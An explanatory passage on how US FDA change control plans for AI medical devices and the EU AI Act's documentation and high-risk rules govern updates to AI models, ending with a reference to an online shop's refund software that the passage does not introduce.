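In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to a medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. A 2022 law makes an exception for changes covered by a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews in advance. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

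- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve and how users will learn about it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If an update follows the plan and achieves those results, the company can release it without another submission. The choice of required results is therefore important. For example, an update could keep the required sensitivity at the company's own threshold but rescale the scores, which would change the number of alerts at a hospital that uses a different threshold.

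Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of each model's capabilities and limitations. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, its release date, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. They don't include calibration, the clustering of errors or the cases that a new version gets wrong, and the article sets no notice period for replacing a version.

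The Act's rules for high-risk systems go further, but they did not yet apply in December 2026. They require the maker of such a system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. For systems that keep learning after release, they also let the maker have changes assessed in advance, much like the FDA's plans. The online shop's refund software would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to negotiate with its supplier to get advance notice of a new version or calibration figures for it.
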